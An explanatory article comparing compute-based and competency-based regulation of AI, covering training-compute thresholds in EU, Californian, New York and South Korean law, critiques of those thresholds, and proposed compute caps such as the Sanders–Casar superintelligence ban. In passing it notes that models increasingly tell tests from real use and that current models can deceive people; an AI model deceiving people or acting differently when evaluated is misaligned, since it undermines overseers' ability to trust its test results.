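# Competency-based versus compute-based regulation of AI development

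## What does each approach regulate?

Compute-based and competency-based regulation are two ways for a government to decide which artificial intelligence to restrict, and when. A compute-based rule restricts a model based on how much calculation, or "compute", a developer used to build it, while a competency-based rule restricts a finished system based on whether it does a particular job well enough for people to trust it with that job. Only a few companies train models large enough to fall under a compute-based rule, whereas a competency-based rule can apply to anyone who uses an AI system for a job such as driving a taxi or reading X-rays.

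### How a model becomes a product

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a structure called an architecture. Training sets the values of those parameters. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes a process in which the developer repeatedly exposes the model to a large amount of data, and the parameters change a little each time so that the model learns from the data. Programmers don't write the resulting skills by hand, which is one reason developers often find out what a model can do only after they have trained it.

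A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, such as drafting contracts and correcting a pupil's algebra, and other companies can build it into many products. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than a hundred independent experts, divides the development of such a model into stages. In pre-training, which takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, the model learns broad knowledge from billions or trillions of examples. In post-training, the developer refines it, for instance by training it on a collection of medical images, or by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones. The developer then combines the model with other components, such as a chat window, web access and filters that block harmful requests.

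The result of that last step is an AI system. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, such as GPT-5, with an interface and other software. The distinction is less clear in law than in this example. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. It found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms and 43 of "AI model", and many of the model definitions described a model only by its place in a system. The paper proposes that a model consists of the trained parameters and the architecture, and that a system adds everything else, including the interface. The distinction can determine who is held responsible for a harm. A Chinese court convicted the developers of an application called AlienChat of producing obscene material. It held them responsible,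 rather than the maker of the underlying model, because components they had added led the model to produce the material.

When assessing competence, it helps to define "system" even more broadly, to include the instructions people give the model and the human supervision around it. For a patient, using a model alone is different from using the same model with a nurse checking every answer. Unlike training compute, which is a property of the model, competence therefore depends on the whole system.

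Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model, each a single piece of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. It is easy to confuse FLOP with FLOP/s, the number of operations a chip can perform each second. Heim and Koessler give the example of the NVIDIA A100, an AI chip rated at 312 trillion operations per second. Running one for a week comes to about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. To reach 10²⁵ FLOP, the level at which extra duties begin under the European Union's AI Act, a developer would need some 53,000 of those chips for a week, or a tenth as many for ten weeks, even if they all ran at full rated speed.

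### The stages at which a rule can apply

In *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, Stout (2026), director of innovation policy at the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a US research centre, criticises policy debate for tending to treat "AI" as one object when it is a layered system in which different interventions work in very different ways. His criticism is fair, whether or not one accepts his proposals. Following a model from one stage to the next helps show what a regulator could control at each.

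During training, the regulator can learn how big the run will be from the chips, electricity, data and plan, but nobody can yet test the finished model. The developer may then deploy the model internally, using it inside the company before releasing it to the public or without ever doing so. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that outsiders know least about this stage. If the developer releases the model, it may let people use it over the internet while keeping the parameters on its own computers, or it may publish the parameters for anyone to download, in which case it cannot recall them. Finally, someone uses a system for a particular task, such as sorting scans in a hospital or assessing loans at a bank.

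The EU's AI Act has its own terms for some of these steps. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines "placing on the market" as the first time a provider makes a system or a general-purpose model available in the Union, and "putting into service" as the supply of a system for first use for its intended purpose. The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models in research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Internal deployment is hard to place in these categories. Under the Commission's *General FAQ*, it counts as placing on the market if the company needs the internal process to provide a product or service to others, or if the process affects the rights of people in the Union.

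A compute rule first applies when a model is trained, though the duties it triggers may continue through release and beyond. A competency rule applies when a system is about to do a job and for as long as it does that job. If a company trains a powerful model but never gives it a job that the law recognises, a competency rule may not cover the model.

### Compute thresholds and compute caps

Competency-based regulation applies to what a model can do, while compute-based regulation applies to how much arithmetic went into it. The usual reason for starting with compute is that a developer can estimate it before training begins. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) concedes that tying scrutiny to specific capabilities and risks would be more direct, but capabilities often come to light only after training, or even after release. How well training compute indicates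 danger is disputed.

Compute rules come in two forms. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply but training remains lawful. A compute cap is an amount above which training is illegal. Road law has both kinds of rule for lorries. Lorries above a certain weight need extra inspections and a driver with a special licence, while a weight limit on a weak bridge bans heavier lorries from crossing it.

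The EU rule is a threshold. According to the Commission, a provider whose model meets it, or will meet it, must give notice within two weeks, then evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and guard against theft. The provider may argue that the model lacks the capabilities the law presumes it has, and if the Commission agrees, the extra duties no longer apply. Heim and Koessler defend thresholds in this role, as an "initial filter" that selects models for closer study, with later, more precise tests determining which safeguards each one needs.

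The literature does not use terms for these limits consistently. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how states could enforce international AI agreements, uses "threshold" for both forms. Activity above a "strict" threshold is prohibited, while activity above a "regulated" one needs a licence or monitoring. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which argues that governments should have the means to pause AI development, mentions an "initial ceiling" of 10²⁵ FLOP, but crossing it leads to closer scrutiny. It is safest to classify a limit by what happens to a developer who exceeds it.

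Licensing falls between a threshold and a cap. Under one scheme in *Domestic frontier AI regulation*, only developers who submit to oversight could train potentially risky systems, so a large run would be legal for one company and illegal for another. This is still closer to a threshold, because a developer that meets the conditions can use any amount of compute.

Neither form regulates much of what people do with a model once it exists. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that compute thresholds are a useful "pre-screen" at the training stage but not a system for governing what happens afterward.

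### The driving test and the medical licence

A driving test is a familiar example of competency-based regulation. An examiner watches the candidate drive on real roads and grades the driving against a published standard. The examiner doesn't need to know how the candidate's brain produces the driving. The licence covers only some vehicles, it may carry conditions such as wearing glasses, and a court can take it away.

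*Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance* (Frazier and Reddie, 2025) argues that AI rules should follow the context of use. It compares large Ford pickup trucks, which experienced drivers take through a narrow street at 10 miles an hour, with small Fiats that inexperienced teenagers drive at 90. The Fiats are more dangerous even though the trucks are more powerful, and the same speed limits and licensing standards apply to both. Competency-based regulation is narrower than regulation by context of use. A law against using AI to commit fraud regulates use, but it doesn't require anyone to show that a system is good at anything. A competency standard sets out what an AI system must show before it does a particular job and what it must keep showing afterwards.

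Medical licensing is more elaborate. Penn LDI, a health-policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, outlines the American system while describing a proposal to license AI in a similar way. A doctor first earns an accredited degree, passes national examinations and works for a period under supervision. The licence then comes with a scope of practice, which defines the services the clinician may provide, to which patients and how independently. Each hospital decides separately which procedures the clinician may perform there, and can suspend that permission. Clinicians continue their education, and state medical boards investigate complaints and can revoke a licence.

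The examination is a small part of medical licensing, much of which consists of limiting what doctors may do and monitoring their practice. A competency standard for an AI system would similarly have to specify the task, the conditions of use and the required level of performance, and provide for withdrawing the system if it fell below that level. It would also have to specify what performance the system is judged against. For example, a driving system might be as good as the average driver but not as good as a careful one.

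### Capability and competence

A capability is something a model can do at its best, whether or not anyone wants it done. Competence is dependable performance of a stated job, under stated conditions, to a stated standard. The two can differ greatly. Suppose a system reads a certain kind of scan correctly with probability 0.8, and its errors are independent. Over ten scans, the chance that it gets at least one right is 1 − 0.2¹⁰, or almost 100%, while the chance that it gets all ten right is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. The system has the capability to read such scans, but few hospitals would call it competent.

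The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which drew on evidence published before December 2025, gives an example of this gap from medicine. Leading systems passed professional licensing examinations and diagnosed more accurately than physicians in some simulated settings, but they lacked the reliability and consistency that clinical work requires. Newer systems may have narrowed the gap, but passing an examination would still be weak evidence that they had. Examiners can test a person on a few skills and infer the rest because human abilities tend to occur together. Experts call the abilities of AI systems "jagged" because a system may excel at a hard task and fail at a closely related easy one.

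Legal texts use both ideas without always distinguishing them. The AI Act defines the performance of an AI system as its ability to achieve its intended purpose, which includes the specific context and conditions of use. This is close to competence, although the definition sets no level that a system must reach. The same Act describes a general-purpose model as one "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks". That phrase refers to the model's breadth and does not certify it for any of those tasks.

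The two ideas call for different tests. A competency test measures whether a system is good enough at a job. A dangerous-capability test measures whether a model could help somebody do serious harm, such as a cyberattack or an attack with a biological weapon, so a high score is a bad result. The same skill can matter in both tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a competition in which an AI agent (a system that acts with little human oversight) found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. A company that wants a tool to check its own code might consider that rate good or too low, but an official worried about hacking would see it as a warning either way.

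The scan example also shows why the two tests need different statistics. A dangerous-capability test should measure the best the model can do, because an attacker can often try ten times and throw away nine failures, while a competency test should measure how often the model is wrong, because a patient gets one diagnosis. Developers gain from a high score on a competency test, so the examiner has to make sure that the model did not see the questions in training. They gain from a low score on a dangerous-capability test, so the examiner has to make sure that the testers tried hard enough to bring the capability out. Both kinds of testing are more complicated now that it is more common for models to distinguish a test from real use.

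Dangerous-capability tests usually accompany compute rules. In Heim and Koessler's scheme, compute determines which models to examine, and evaluations of their capabilities then help determine the safeguards. A rule can therefore depend on what a model is able to do without measuring competency as a driving test does. A result on one kind of test also doesn't determine the result on the other, since a model that dependably helps pharmacists might also help someone poison people.

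### Two meanings of "competency", and two moratoria

In American debates, "competency" can also mean the fitness of a particular level of government to regulate a particular matter. In ICLE's press statement *Executive Order to Establish Unified National AI Standard Secures U.S. Competitiveness* (2025), Stout praised a presidential order for its focus on "regulatory competence", by which he meant that Washington would set standards for the underlying models while the states kept their powers over fraud, privacy, consumer protection and crime. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports the economic theory behind such divisions of labour, under which each issue belongs to the most local government that can manage it and bears the full effects of its own policies. The full title of ICLE's *Beyond a Moratorium*, an article about state legislation, includes the phrase "competency-based approach". Below,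 the word refers to an AI system's competence at a job, except where the subject is the dispute between Washington and the states.

"Moratorium" is ambiguous in the same way. A training moratorium legally bars companies from training AI models above some level. Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems* criticised a six-month halt of this kind. A state-law moratorium is a federal bar on US states making or enforcing their own AI laws. A ten-year version failed in Congress in 2025, and *AI Federalism* (Bullock, 2025) recounts that Republicans tried to attach a state-law moratorium to a defence bill that November.

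## How do training-compute thresholds work, and how well do they track risk?

A rule that starts from training compute needs a number that a developer can work out before the model exists. For most language models a short formula supplies one:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The forward pass, which predicts the next token, takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. The backward pass, which works out how to change each parameter to reduce the error, takes about four more operations per parameter.

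The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) apply the formula to a language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens:

6 × (3.8 × 10⁹) × (3.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 7.5 × 10²² FLOP

That is less than a hundredth of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Leading models seemed to use around 15 trillion tokens at the start of 2025, according to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025). A model trained on that much data would reach 10²⁵ FLOP at about 110 billion parameters and 10²⁶ at about 1.1 trillion.

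The formula suits dense models, in which every parameter helps to process every token. A developer can instead multiply the number of chips by the seconds they run, their rated speed and the share of that speed they achieve. The Commission assumes 50% for that share in its worked examples, so a real run would need about twice as many chips as one at full rated speed.

### What goes into the total

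Training is messier than the formula implies, so the European Commission had to decide which computation counts toward a model's total. Its general rule is that providers should count everything that contributes to the model's capabilities. If a provider generates 100 private training examples with another model and keeps the best ten, it must count the computation used to generate all 100. Providers may leave out safety tests, failed experiments whose results they discard, and some of the computation for other models used in the training.

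Providers' compute estimates are allowed to be off by up to 30%. A company that reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP could therefore have used 1.04 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold, and still have made an acceptable estimate. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute grows about fourfold a year, so an error of this size affects only whether the few models close to the threshold are counted as above it.

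Heim and Koessler disagree with the EU on a more important question, whether to count post-training. The AI Act counts it, but they would count only the large pre-training run, partly because fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total and rarely much more (the largest ordinary case they knew of was about 14%). Yet they also report that post-training improvements can raise capabilities as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. Because post-training can add so much capability with so little compute, it is a problem for any compute rule, whether or not the rule counts it. Their case for leaving it out has also weakened since 2024, because developers now use much more compute for post-training.

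### What crossing a threshold requires

Most current laws set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's. They differ more in their requirements and penalties.

| Law | Threshold | Status in October 2026 | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | In force since January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
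| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | 10²⁶ FLOP | In force since January 2026, with a grace period for fines | 30 million won, for ignoring a corrective order |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ operations | Revoked in January 2025 | Not applicable |

The EU uses a second, lower threshold to decide which models are general-purpose. The European Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can produce language, or make images or video from text. These criteria are only indicative. A model that took 10²⁴ FLOP but can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose. Providers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

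The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and this presumption triggers the extra duties. Because companies plan large runs and reserve the chips in advance, the provider has to estimate the total compute before pre-training starts. If the estimate is above the threshold, the provider has two weeks from then to notify the Commission, so the notice can be due before training begins. If the estimate is below the threshold, the provider must keep monitoring the total.

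A provider that contests the presumption carries the burden of proof. It can submit actual or forecast test results to show that the model isn't among the most advanced. It can't argue that safeguards make a highly capable model safe, because the Commission treats safeguards as a way to meet the duties. The duties continue while the Commission decides, and a provider whose challenge succeeds must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially. The Commission can also designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

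This procedure partly corrects for an ageing threshold. The threshold stays at 10²⁵ until someone changes it, while the standard for "most advanced" rises every year, so a provider just above the line should find the presumption easier to rebut as time passes. The provider would still have to make its case for each model, and the Commission would have to read every submission.

Most companies that adapt someone else's general-purpose model avoid the obligations of a provider. Under the European Commission's interpretation, a company that modifies a model becomes a provider itself only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

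Enforcement has only just begun. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission gained the power on 2 August 2026 to evaluate models before release, restrict their market access and fine their providers. On 29 August its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set of requests, about safety, security and outside evaluations, went to companies that the Commission hasn't named, and the other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Amendments to the AI Act that summer postponed the rules for high-risk uses but left those for general-purpose models on schedule (Mondaq, *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force*).

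California's SB 53 relies more on public disclosure. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the law covers any company that has trained, or started to train, a model above the threshold, with heavier duties for those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Every covered developer must publish a report on a new model's release date, intended uses and restrictions. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, contrasts this with the EU, where developers must give similar information to regulators. Under SB 53, the largest companies must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law doesn't require developers to get permission to train or release a model.

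New York's RAISE Act, as amended, is close to California's law. An earlier version also used a compute-cost threshold of $100 million to decide which models it covered. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that the final version adopts California's definition of a covered model. The amendments also define large developers by revenue. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that they cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. As in California, large developers will have to publish and follow safety frameworks. New York gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California allows 15 days for most incidents. Illinois' SB 315 also ties duties to training compute.

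South Korea's AI Basic Act leaves its training-compute threshold to a government decree, which set it at 10²⁶ FLOP. Companies whose systems exceed it must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and have a process for monitoring and responding to safety incidents. The government promised not to impose fines for at least a year.

All of these laws follow the approach of President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023. The order told companies to notify the US government of training above 10²⁶ operations, describe how they protected the model's parameters, and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. It set a lower threshold of 10²³ for models trained on biological sequences such as DNA. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025, as Caputo recounts, but California has since adopted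 its 10²⁶ threshold. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that used the threshold, SB 1047, in 2024 and questioned whether compute was the right test. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same figure but requires far less of developers.

### The case for counting compute

Heim and Koessler begin with scaling laws, which are regularities researchers found by training many models of different sizes. As compute grows, a model's loss (roughly, how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen) falls along a smooth curve. Kaplan and colleagues published the best-known early version in 2020. In it, loss was proportional to compute raised to the power of about −0.05, so ten times the compute cuts the loss by around 11%. Small reductions in loss have accompanied large gains in what models can do, such as writing working software.

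Loss matters to a regulator only as a sign of risk, so the argument must also show that lower loss tends to bring greater capability and that greater capability tends to bring greater risk. Heim and Koessler argue that both generally hold. A model that is better at finding security flaws helps attackers as well as defenders, and people rely more heavily on a better model, so its failures do more damage. But each step makes compute a less reliable guide to risk. They call compute a crude proxy for capabilities and an even cruder one for risk, so they would use it only as a first filter.

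The other arguments for compute thresholds are administrative, and these probably matter more. A compute rule can apply before there is a model to test. Compute is also expensive, so a high threshold exempts start-ups and universities and covers companies that can afford the paperwork. Outsiders can also check compute use, at least in principle, because large training runs need many chips in buildings that draw a lot of power.

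It is less clear how well outsiders can check training compute in practice. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that cloud companies already record the chips and hours each customer uses, and that software has recognised AI training from signs such as power consumption with 95% accuracy. Those results come from cooperative settings. The EU, the US and the UK have all relied on developers' self-reported figures, and a developer determined to avoid a threshold has several ways to keep a capable model's reported figure below it.

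### Hooker's and Ball's objections

Sara Hooker, then head of the research arm of the AI company Cohere, made the most cited case against thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) summarises her argument for policymakers. Cleaner data, better designs and improvements after pre-training can make a model more capable without a matching rise in compute. Risk also depends on things that a count of operations leaves out, such as what the training data contained, where people use the model and how much work went into making it safe. Cohere trains models itself, so it has a stake in how governments regulate them, though that doesn't make the argument wrong.

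Some of that evidence is weaker than it looks. Cohere points out that Falcon 180B, with 180 billion parameters, does worse than Llama-3 8B, which has 8 billion. But thresholds count operations, and the smaller model was trained on far more text, about 15 trillion tokens against 3.5 trillion. By the formula above, Falcon took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and Llama about 7.2 × 10²³, so Falcon used only about five times as much compute despite having 22 times as many parameters. The example still supports Hooker, since the model trained with less compute did better.

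Cohere also objected in 2024 that existing models were unlikely to meet the thresholds, so regulators would overlook present risks. That objection soon stopped applying to the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and the concern now is that the threshold covers too many models. By June 2025, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks training runs, had counted more than 30 models above it. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April 2026 that tens of models would probably exceed it in the coming months.

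Dean Ball, a policy writer who later advised the Trump White House on AI, had predicted this problem in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, which compares compute with the size of a bank. American law imposes stricter requirements on larger banks, and although this distorts their behaviour, banks generally want to grow. AI developers want to spend less on compute for any given result even without regulation, and a threshold gives them another reason to do so.

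Ball concludes that regulators have two bad options. If they raise the threshold as the leading models grow, it will cover only the largest companies, while smaller ones soon reach the same capabilities below it. If they leave it unchanged, cheaper chips will bring more and more of the industry under rules meant for a few firms. He would keep some reporting at the frontier but base regulation on existing law, technical standards and better testing. His claim that smaller companies will soon reach the same capabilities depends on how fast training becomes more efficient.

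### How quickly a fixed threshold ages

Estimates of that speed differ widely. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, or close to a threefold gain each year. A later estimate is about 6× a year. Aaron Scher has suggested 16–60× a year for developers catching up with something a leading model can already do. The figures differ partly because the lowest is based on about a decade of data on how well models predict text, while the highest is based on recent scores on capability tests, which developers can also raise through post-training.

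If efficiency improves by a factor of r each year, the compute needed for a fixed result falls tenfold in ln 10 ÷ ln r years. Suppose that a result takes 10²⁶ FLOP today:

| Yearly efficiency gain | Time until it takes 10²⁵ FLOP | Compute needed after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 2.1 years | 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 6× | 1.3 years | 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP |
| 16× | 0.8 years | 2.4 × 10²² FLOP |
| 60× | 0.6 years | 4.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP |

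The bottom right figure is a reason to doubt that the highest rate could last. Three A100 chips can do about that much computation in a week, and it seems unlikely that anyone will train a model equal to today's frontier models on so little. A rate of 60× may describe a short burst, or a few skills that are easy to copy. But even at the slowest estimated rate, the compute needed for a given result falls from California's threshold to the EU's in about two years, which is less time than the EU took to negotiate the AI Act.

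Growth in the largest training runs also affects where the threshold should be, but it is a reason to raise it, whereas efficiency gains are a reason to lower it. If the leading models' compute grows fourfold a year, a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would have to rise to 6.4 × 10²⁶ after three years to keep picking them out. If efficiency grows threefold a year, the same threshold would have to fall to 3.7 × 10²³ to catch every model with a certain dangerous ability. Those figures differ by a factor of about 1,700. A single threshold can't serve both purposes for long, so a legislature has to choose between them.

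Heim and Koessler recognise conflicting reasons to move the threshold. More efficient training methods are a reason to lower it, while the growing burden on smaller firms, or evidence that models just above it are harmless, is a reason to raise it. Regulators could instead measure "effective compute", which adjusts the raw count for better methods. This would track capability more closely, but someone would have to estimate the adjustment for every model, and the spread between 3× and 60× shows how much people could disagree about it.

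### Capability that training compute misses

Training-compute thresholds made most sense when the leading developers improved their models mainly by making pre-training larger. GPT-5, released in August 2025, is more capable than GPT-4.5, released that February, but Epoch estimates that OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5. OpenAI hasn't published either figure. If the estimate is right, a regulator who went by training compute would have ranked the less capable model higher. Epoch attributes the drop in compute to a shift of effort into post-training and expected later models to use more compute again, so the case doesn't show that scale has stopped mattering.

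Developers can also use more computation when a model answers. A reasoning model writes out long intermediate steps before it replies, and a system can make several attempts at a problem and choose the best. A dense model uses about two operations per parameter for each token it writes, so one with 100 billion parameters uses about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP to write 10,000 tokens. It would have to do this five billion times to match a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP. A company could use a thousand times as much computation on one difficult question and still use far less than the training run did.

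*Beyond Training* gives a hypothetical case in which a capability that would need 10²⁶ training FLOP in a model that answers at once needs only 10²⁴ in a model that works on its answer for longer. The actual saving will vary from task to task. The paper finds that the EU's threshold, the revoked US order and the UK's voluntary approach all leave out computation at the time of use. In Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, Ball adds that SB 1047 probably would not have covered o1-preview, OpenAI's first public reasoning model, though the bill was written for the next generation of frontier models.

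Distillation causes a different problem. A developer trains a small "student" model on the output of a large "parent", and the student picks up much of the parent's skill at a fraction of the cost. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the compute used to train the parent doesn't count towards the student's total. This is partly reasonable, because the parent may already be regulated and counting its compute could bring dozens of small models into the strictest category. But a student is cheaper to run and easier to distribute than its parent, so it may make the same skill available to many more people.

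According to JD Supra, one version of New York's RAISE Act covered distilled models whose compute cost more than $5 million, while California's law has no such clause. The final act uses California's definition of a covered model, so the provision appears to have been dropped.

### A filter that regulators have to maintain

Defenders of thresholds accept most of these facts but don't think they rule thresholds out. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that a regulator who wants to test models for dangerous capabilities must first decide which models to test. Without a compute threshold, every developer might have to pay for expensive tests, including start-ups whose models almost certainly pose no such danger. Choosing models by their number of users or by evidence of harm would be possible only after release, which is too late for a model that could help someone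 build a weapon.

The article uses the threshold to address dangerous abilities that no model has yet, and assumes that they will appear first in the models trained with the most compute. Efficiency gains don't refute this assumption, because the leading companies also apply better methods to their larger runs. If tests on one generation find nothing alarming, regulators can raise the threshold for the next. The article doesn't address what to do once a dangerous ability has spread to small models, so Ball's point about leakage is still an objection to relying on thresholds alone.

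GPT-5 is a harder case for this defence because it was the most capable model but not the one trained with the most compute. A low enough threshold would still catch it, since GPT-5 very probably used more than 10²⁵ FLOP and a filter only has to bring models to the regulator's attention, not rank them correctly. A threshold set close to the compute of the largest training run would be more likely to miss such a model.

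The defence also depends on regulators changing the threshold when they should. The European Commission can do so by itself, through a delegated act, without reopening the law. Bertuzzi reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (July 2025) that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, and that experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. Ansari cites a proposal by Erben and colleagues to raise the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP and review it regularly. The Commission had still not committed itself by April 2026, according to Bertuzzi, and in September the threshold remained at 10²⁵ FLOP. In California, a state agency must recommend updates to the definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

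## Should the largest training runs be paused or capped?

The EU, California and South Korea let developers train a model of any size if they meet certain duties. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced a much stricter bill in the US Congress. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 in the Senate, H.R. 10538 in the House) would halt large training runs until a new federal department had rules for them, and would permanently ban building an AI that outperforms people at most things. The halt is based on training compute, and the permanent ban is based on capability.

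### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The pause would apply to "advanced" AI systems. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reports that the House bill generally defines these as systems trained with at least 10²⁵ integer or floating-point operations, and that the head of the new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust this figure every year. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, and companies could not deploy unreleased ones.

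According to Stan's *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026), the pause would start at once and end when the department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. Developers would also have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment (Roll Call, *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). So 10²⁵ would be a compute cap during the pause and a licensing threshold afterwards. A bill introduced in the U.S. Congress in 2025 defined advanced AI in almost the same words, but it set the figure at 10²⁶ and its purpose was testing rather than a halt.

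The pause has no deadline, so a president who disliked the law could prolong it by leaving posts empty, and Congress could do so by withholding money. The ban on modification could also cause trouble, because more than 30 models had already passed 10²⁵ FLOP by mid-2025. Taken literally, the ban would stop a company from retraining a released model to correct a dangerous fault, unless the law made an exception.

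The permanent ban covers artificial superintelligence, which its sponsors redefined within three weeks. Sanders and Casar's one-page summary of 3 September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included any system whose capabilities "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. That definition could arguably cover today's leading models. Their press release of 23 September, which appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, instead requires a system to exceed human performance across most domains. Both versions also cover any system capable enough to disempower humanity, for instance by overthrowing the US government.

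Applying this definition would be much harder than counting operations. A regulator would have to choose the domains and decide whether to compare the system with average people or with experts. Nobody can safely test whether a system could overthrow a government, so the regulator would have to infer this from the system's other abilities.

The bill partly addresses this problem by also banning systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call lists the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. This may be the broadest clause in the bill, since today's models can already deceive people. How many existing models it would ban depends on how much deception counts. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* concludes that the bill would not automatically prohibit every existing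 chatbot. The department could order a company to modify a dangerous system, disconnect it from the internet or disable it.

Company decision-makers who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and so could individuals who acted on their own. The Standard adds that others could face a ten-year ban from the AI industry. The sponsors compare the prison terms with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could forfeit assets and intellectual property, and the sponsors also want a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* defines as forcing a company to dissolve and permanently stop doing business.

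Both bills were still in committee when Democrats won the House and the Senate on 3 November 2026. The next day, Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the bill's original backers, called for a pause and a ban (Tom's Hardware, *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*). *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Sanders will have a Senate majority behind him when he tries again in January. That majority is made up of his party allies, who may not all vote for the bill. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce theirs. They would then need President Trump's signature or two-thirds of both chambers, and Trump's Executive Order 14409 rules out even mandatory licensing of new models. The bill therefore has little chance of becoming law soon, but it is the most detailed American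 proposal for a compute cap.

### Why proposed caps differ by a factor of 1,000

Other proposals set different limits. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about superintelligence, would forbid training above 10²⁴ FLOP under an international agreement led by the United States and China. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, by Al Ramiah and co-authors, sets an initial ceiling of 10²⁵ FLOP, which works more like a threshold than a cap. Two campaigners, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute and Andrea Miotti of ControlAI, favour a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP.

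The table shows what each figure would mean in practice. It assumes 15 trillion tokens of training data, a ten-week run, and A100 chips that achieve half their rated speed and draw 400 watts each. With newer chips, each run would need fewer chips and less power, but the ratios between the rows would stay the same.

| Limit | Proposed by | Largest dense model | Chips needed | Power for the chips |
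|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | MIRI researchers | 11 billion parameters | 1,060 | 0.4 megawatts |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | Al Ramiah and co-authors; Sanders and Casar | 110 billion parameters | 10,600 | 4 megawatts |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | Aguirre and Miotti | 11 trillion parameters | 1.06 million | 420 megawatts |

These proposals are meant to stop different things. A cap of 10²⁷ operations is ten times California's threshold, so it would leave most existing models legal and prevent companies from going much further. A cap of 10²⁴ would ban repeating some training runs from years ago. Falcon 180B, which anyone could download in 2023, took almost four times that much compute.

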